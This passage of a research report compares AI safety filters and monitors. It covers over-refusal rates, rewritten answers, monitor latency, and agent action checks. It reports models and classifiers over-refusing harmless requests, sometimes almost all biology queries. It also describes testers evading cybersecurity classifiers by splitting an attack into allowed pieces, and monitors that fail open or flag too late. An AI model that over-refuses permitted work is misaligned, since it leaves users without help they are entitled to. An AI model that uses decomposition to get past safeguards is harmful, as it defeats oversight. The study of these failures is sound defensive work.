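| Requests | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful answers without a filter | 50 | 500 |
| Harmful answers prevented | 45 | 450 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 10 | 9,900 |
| Harmless requests blocked per harmful answer prevented | 0.2 | 22 |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns, but for each harmful answer it prevents, it blocks 99 times as many harmless requests in ordinary traffic as in the test set. An operator therefore can't tell from a test-set result whether the filter is worth using.

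An answer filter with the same error rates would also prevent 450 harmful answers and block 9,900 harmless requests. It would have the advantage of leaving most of the model's refusals in place, whereas the request filter would replace 8,550 of them with block messages. People with harmless requests would be better served by whichever filter raises fewer false alarms.

If the two filters' errors were independent, using both would prevent 495 harmful answers and block 19,701 harmless requests. Adding the second filter would prevent 45 more harmful answers but block 9,801 more harmless requests, or about 218 for each additional harmful answer prevented.

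Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 production requests from two days to compare filtering both requests and answers with filtering answers alone. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| | Both | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations blocked | 224 | 172 |
| Harmless requests among them | 178 | 140 |
| Harmful answers shown | about 118 | about 120 |

Without the request filter, 38 more harmless requests were answered and about two more harmful answers reached users. The ratio is about 19 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 on the test set, so by this measure the case for filtering only answers is stronger here. The effect on the whole service is small, because only about one request in 2,900 changes from blocked to answered.

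Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the production conversations, so an automatic grader assigned all the labels. A few labelling errors could erase or reverse a difference of two harmful answers. The replay has no relevance labels, so it can't confirm the large gap in usefulness. The published comparison doesn't include filtering requests alone. The evidence still supports the finding that adding a request filter to an answer filter blocks more harmless requests. Both arrangements also missed far more harmful answers than the two by which they differ.

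### Rewriting flagged answers

Rewriting recovered most of the answers that the filter would have blocked. In the version Hu and colleagues selected, probes on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, determine whether a flagged answer needs a safer version or a refusal suited to the request. They also identify the subject, which the system uses to choose its instructions. Qwen3-4B then writes the replacement, and the filter checks it once.

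In the main test, replacements for 117 of the 120 flagged answers passed this check, and human reviewers rated all 117 safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%, slightly above the level with no filter. On ToxicChat, usefulness rose from 92.55% to 95.99%, and the number of blocked conversations fell from 230 to 28. Harmful exposure did not change on either set, because rewriting can't fix harmful answers that the filter misses.

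The gain in usefulness overstates what users recovered, because the system sent 83 of the 120 flagged answers for refusal and only 37 for rewriting. When the researchers reviewed 109 of the replacements, the 72 refusals averaged 61 words, compared with 326 for the original answers. In one case, a user claimed that Hindus were less intelligent than other people. The original answer explained why this was false and what accounts for differences between groups. The replacement said the request violated a policy and suggested looking at evidence-based discussions. Both versions received the highest relevance score.

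The 37 rewritten answers kept more of their content, shrinking from an average of 382 words to 248, but they too could lose what the user wanted. When one user asked for suggestions about fetish dating apps, the rewritten answer removed every app's name and gave general advice about "alternative lifestyles" and meeting strangers safely, yet reviewers counted it as relevant.

The most serious loss was in conversations related to self-harm, where some rewritten answers left out a crisis hotline or another source of help that the original had included. The study's records don't show how often this happened. The usefulness score couldn't detect the problem, because a reply without that information could still be safe and relevant.

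One likely cause is how the researchers tuned the rewriting instructions. An automated search tried different wordings and scored the results. In the public version, passing the filter made up 60% of the score, relevance 30% and a separate judgement of harmlessness 10%, with extra penalties for failures such as harmful or empty replies. The formula doesn't specifically reward keeping a hotline number, and a passage about suicide may trigger the filter. The researchers call for extra safeguards on sensitive subjects. Software could, for example, add crisis information to every rewritten reply about self-harm.

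### Over-refusal in recent models

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Besides XSTest, researchers use OR-Bench, which collects harmless prompts that seem toxic, across many kinds of harm. They also use OR-Bench-Hard, which keeps only the prompts closest to the line between safe and unsafe.

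*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 with 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed. The table shows refusals on three harmless sets and one harmful set, HarmBench. For Claude Opus 5, it separates the model's own refusals from blocks by Anthropic's classifiers.

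| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by a classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
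| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish these models, so a low score on it is weak evidence that a model handles borderline requests well. FalseReject is still difficult for all six. Haiku 4.5 refused the most on HarmBench, but it also refused the most on the two harder sets of harmless prompts. A model could achieve a low refusal rate by answering everything, so *RefusalBench* (2026) supplements its 141 prompts about biological research with 15 that a model should refuse.

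Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. Jordan's figures are consistent with this for the model itself, but users also encounter the classifiers, which accounted for almost three-quarters of the refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. The classifiers can act before or during an answer, so the figures don't show how many of these blocks were triggered by the request alone.

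Whether a model refuses seems to depend more on what the request asks for than on its topic. Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and reworded them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions every time.

An average refusal rate can also hide very high rates in particular subjects. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had blocked almost all biology queries so that it could release the model sooner for other uses.

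In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on rules that describe harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People asking about symptoms or lab results should benefit most, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Much of the original over-refusal therefore came from how Anthropic had separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the company could reduce it without changing when the check runs.

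A harmful task can get past such filters when it is split into requests that are harmless on their own. When Anthropic had outside testers attack the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, one group spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the harmful objective. In ten sessions, the testers divided a task into defensive or educational pieces that the rules allowed. Four of these sessions led to a working attack, and in all four a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

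## What each choice costs in time and computing

The delay a check adds depends on when it runs, how fast it is and whether the model keeps working in the meantime.

The table extends the earlier example of a model that starts after half a second and writes a 400-token answer at 50 tokens a second. Each check takes 0.2 seconds, and the streaming checks run after every 20 tokens. All these figures are invented.

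| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 8.5 s |
| Request check, then the model starts | 0.7 s | 8.7 s |
| Request check alongside the model | 0.5 s | 8.5 s |
| Streaming check, model pauses each time | 1.1 s | 12.5 s |
| Streaming check, model keeps writing | 1.1 s | 8.7 s |
| Streaming check, text shown before the verdict | 0.5 s | 8.5 s |
| Finished-answer check, text held back | 8.7 s | 8.7 s |

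Running the request check alongside the model adds no delay here, because the check finishes before the first token is ready. If the check took 0.8 seconds, the system would have to hold back the first 0.3 seconds of text or show 15 tokens before the check finished. If the check then flagged the request, the computing used to write that text would be wasted. Having the model reason about safety before it answers can add far more delay. At 50 tokens a second, 300 tokens of hidden reasoning take six seconds.

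### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

SentGuard, the guard that clears an answer sentence by sentence, keeps unchecked text in a short buffer. To estimate the delay, Yu and colleagues replayed test answers at simulated writing speeds. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, the delay would be

16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds.

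Almost all of this delay disappears if the model writes the next chunk during each check. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the guard finishes checking one chunk before the next is ready. Only the last check adds delay, because the model has nothing left to write. That delay is 36 milliseconds, the same as for a single check on the finished answer. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls slightly behind and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

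The 36 milliseconds is the delay at the end of the answer. At the start, the user waits for a whole chunk and its check. With a slow model that writes 20 tokens a second, the first text would appear 536 milliseconds after writing begins, compared with 50 milliseconds for a first token shown immediately. The simulation also relies on averages, and a very short sentence might not give the guard enough time to finish checking the one before it.

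Overlapping hides the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. If the guard reprocesses the whole answer so far at each of the 16 checks, it processes 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens to monitor a 160-token answer, though a cache can avoid most of the repetition. Stopping harmful answers early saves some computation: on the five test sets, SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer. But if only 1% of a service's answers were harmful, even the largest saving would average 4.5 tokens across all answers, which would offset very little of the guard's computation.

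### Reading activations the model has already computed

A monitor can avoid most of this computation by reading the protected model's activations. *AERIC* (2026) describes one that takes the activations from a single layer at each token, compresses them to 128 numbers and calculates three scores. The first, f, estimates whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. The second, c, measures signs of a safe or supportive answer. The third, r, measures how far the answer has moved from the request in a direction typical of harmful answers. The monitor combines them and smooths the result:

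g = f − αc + βr

m = 0.3 × g + 0.7 × (previous m)

The constants α and β set the weights of the second and third scores. The system raises an alarm when m reaches a threshold (1.39 for Qwen3-8B). If g jumps from 0 to 3 and stays there, m rises to 0.9 at the first token and 1.53 at the second, so smoothing delays the alarm by one token.

The researchers measured the delay on 63 harmful requests, using Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor (GPU) and limiting answers to 64 tokens. They let the model keep writing after an alarm, so early stops couldn't make a monitor look faster. AERIC added about 27 milliseconds (2.34%) to the average time of 1.16 seconds, while Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B added about 924 milliseconds (79.40%). With a second GPU, the guard could have worked while the model wrote, which would hide much of that delay.

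The guard took about 34 times as long as AERIC, although a guard of this size needs about 21,000 times as many arithmetic operations as a probe. Most of AERIC's 27 milliseconds is therefore probably spent moving data and running extra software. An operator that relies on the operation count alone would underestimate the probe's delay.

AERIC's accuracy is modest on implicit harm, where a reply is dangerous only in context. With Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.714 on DiaSafety (a set of conversations) and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B did slightly worse, at 0.683 and 0.822, so AERIC's low delay didn't come with lower accuracy in this comparison. Forecasting alone did much worse on the advice set, at 0.687, but adding the score for signs of a safe answer raised that to 0.843.

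To test early alarms, the researchers chose a threshold that flagged up to 10% of safe answers in separate data. That rate is too high for a monitor that ends answers by itself, but it might suit the first stage of a cascade. When they ran Qwen3-8B on HarmBench with instructions not to refuse, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of the requests. About nine in ten of those alarms came within the first eight tokens. Because every request was openly harmful, the monitor may have been reacting mostly to the requests rather than the answers, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did.

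Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, describe a larger monitor, with about 16 million parameters, that chooses four of the model's layers to read at each token. The system withholds every token until the monitor has cleared it. With Qwen3-8B, this added about 2.33 milliseconds per token, so the delay on a 1,024-token answer is

1,024 × 2.33 ≈ 2,390 milliseconds, or 2.4 seconds.

The total time rose about 12%, from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. The first token arrived 24 milliseconds later, and the writing speed fell from about 53 to 47 tokens a second. Someone reading the answer as it appears would be unlikely to notice, since both speeds are far above reading speed, but a program that needs the complete answer would wait 2.4 seconds longer.

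Holding back each token doesn't help if the monitor detects the harm too late. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a user asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. The monitor first flagged the response at token 105, after the system had released four taunts.

### Why these figures don't form a ranking

It is tempting to conclude from these results that SentGuard is the fastest of the three and ADTGuard the slowest, but the tests measured different things:

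| System | Reported delay | What the researchers timed |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 36 ms per answer | Simulated writing of answers averaging 160 tokens, with checks overlapped |
| AERIC | 2.34% | Answers of up to 64 tokens on an RTX 6000 Ada GPU |
| ADTGuard | 12.36% | Answers of 1,024 tokens on an A800 GPU, with no overlap |

The percentage of time a monitor adds also depends on the protected model's speed. ADTGuard's 2.33 milliseconds is about 12% of the time Qwen3-8B took to write a token in that test. If the monitor took the same time with a model that wrote 200 tokens a second, or one every 5 milliseconds, it would add about 47%.

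Server load also affects delay. Wei and colleagues ran one request at a time, but a busy service processes many together, so a separate guard may have to wait for a free processor. A check that finished while the model was writing the next sentence in a simulation may then take too long. Neither the AERIC nor the ADTGuard test included network delays, which would matter if the guard ran on another machine. Hu and colleagues compared filter positions, but without full latency measurements their results can't rank the positions by speed. A fair ranking would need the same model, hardware, answers and load, and would report the slowest requests as well as the average.

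### Showing text and withdrawing it later

An application can avoid the wait by showing text immediately and removing it if a check later finds a problem. Cloud providers offer this as a setting. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the Azure OpenAI service by default collects an answer in chunks and filters each one before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each token at once and runs the filter in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream and warns the application within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The user may already have seen that text, so Microsoft recommends that the application be able to remove it from the screen.

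A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens of English, which a model writing 50 tokens a second produces in five seconds. People usually read much more slowly than that. If harm begins 300 tokens into the answer, someone reading six tokens a second reaches it after 50 seconds, but the warning arrives within 11 seconds. At these speeds, the warning could come too late only if the harm begins within about the first 34 tokens. In existing tests, harm often does begin that early, as the annotated answers described earlier show. People also skim or copy text before it disappears, and software that receives the answer can act on it at once.

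AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes similar modes for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for providing models. In the asynchronous mode, once the filter identifies inappropriate content, it blocks the chunks that follow, but the user may already have seen some of that content. This mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the service sends the text before the filter finishes checking it.

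OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes checks that developers can add to their own applications. By default, every check finishes before the user sees any output. With streaming switched on, the checks on the request still run first, but the user then sees the answer without waiting for the remaining checks. This protects the user if the request reveals the harm, but they may see a harmful answer if the harm appears only there, as in the pesticide example in *HaloGuard 2.0*.

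Microsoft recommends the buffered mode for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and creative writing. Microsoft originally required customers to apply for the asynchronous mode (Microsoft, 2023), but all customers can now use it.

A slow filter can leave text unchecked, even in a system designed to filter everything. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The application can detect this by looking for an error message in the response. Completing the request anyway keeps the service available, but an operator who never looks for the message may believe that the filter checked every answer.

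When Microsoft's filter blocks a request, the customer pays for evaluating the prompt. If the filter stops an answer partway through, the customer also pays for the tokens already written.

### Why agents have to wait

An agent can't take back a sent email or undo many of the commands it runs, so the safest time to check such an action is just before it happens, even if the agent has to wait.

Running the request check alongside an agent can be dangerous. OpenAI's software for building agents does this by default, and the agent may already have used tools when the check flags the request, according to the software's documentation, *Guardrails*. If the check takes one second and the agent sends an email after 0.6 seconds, the email goes out 0.4 seconds before the verdict. Developers can make the agent wait for the check instead, which OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends when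 the cost or risk of starting is too high.

Waiting for a check at the start doesn't prevent harmful actions that the request didn't reveal. When several agents work in a chain, OpenAI's software checks the request only for the first agent and the final output only for the last. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check next to any tool that can cause a side effect. That check can examine the exact action, such as the recipient and text of an email, but it can't finish until the model has written those details, so some delay is unavoidable. If an agent takes 40 actions and each check lasts 0.3 seconds (invented figures), the checks take 12 seconds in total, which is acceptable in a task that takes several minutes. The operator could reduce that time by checking only actions that are hard to reverse.

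These tool checks cover tools that the developer defines, but not the software's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files. OpenAI recommends pausing for a person's approval before sensitive actions, including shell commands. The application can save the agent's state while the person decides and resume the same task later, even if the wait lasts hours.

For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises developers to block the action if the review times out or is unavailable. Microsoft's text filter lets text through when it times out, which would be a poor default for an agent with access to a company's servers.
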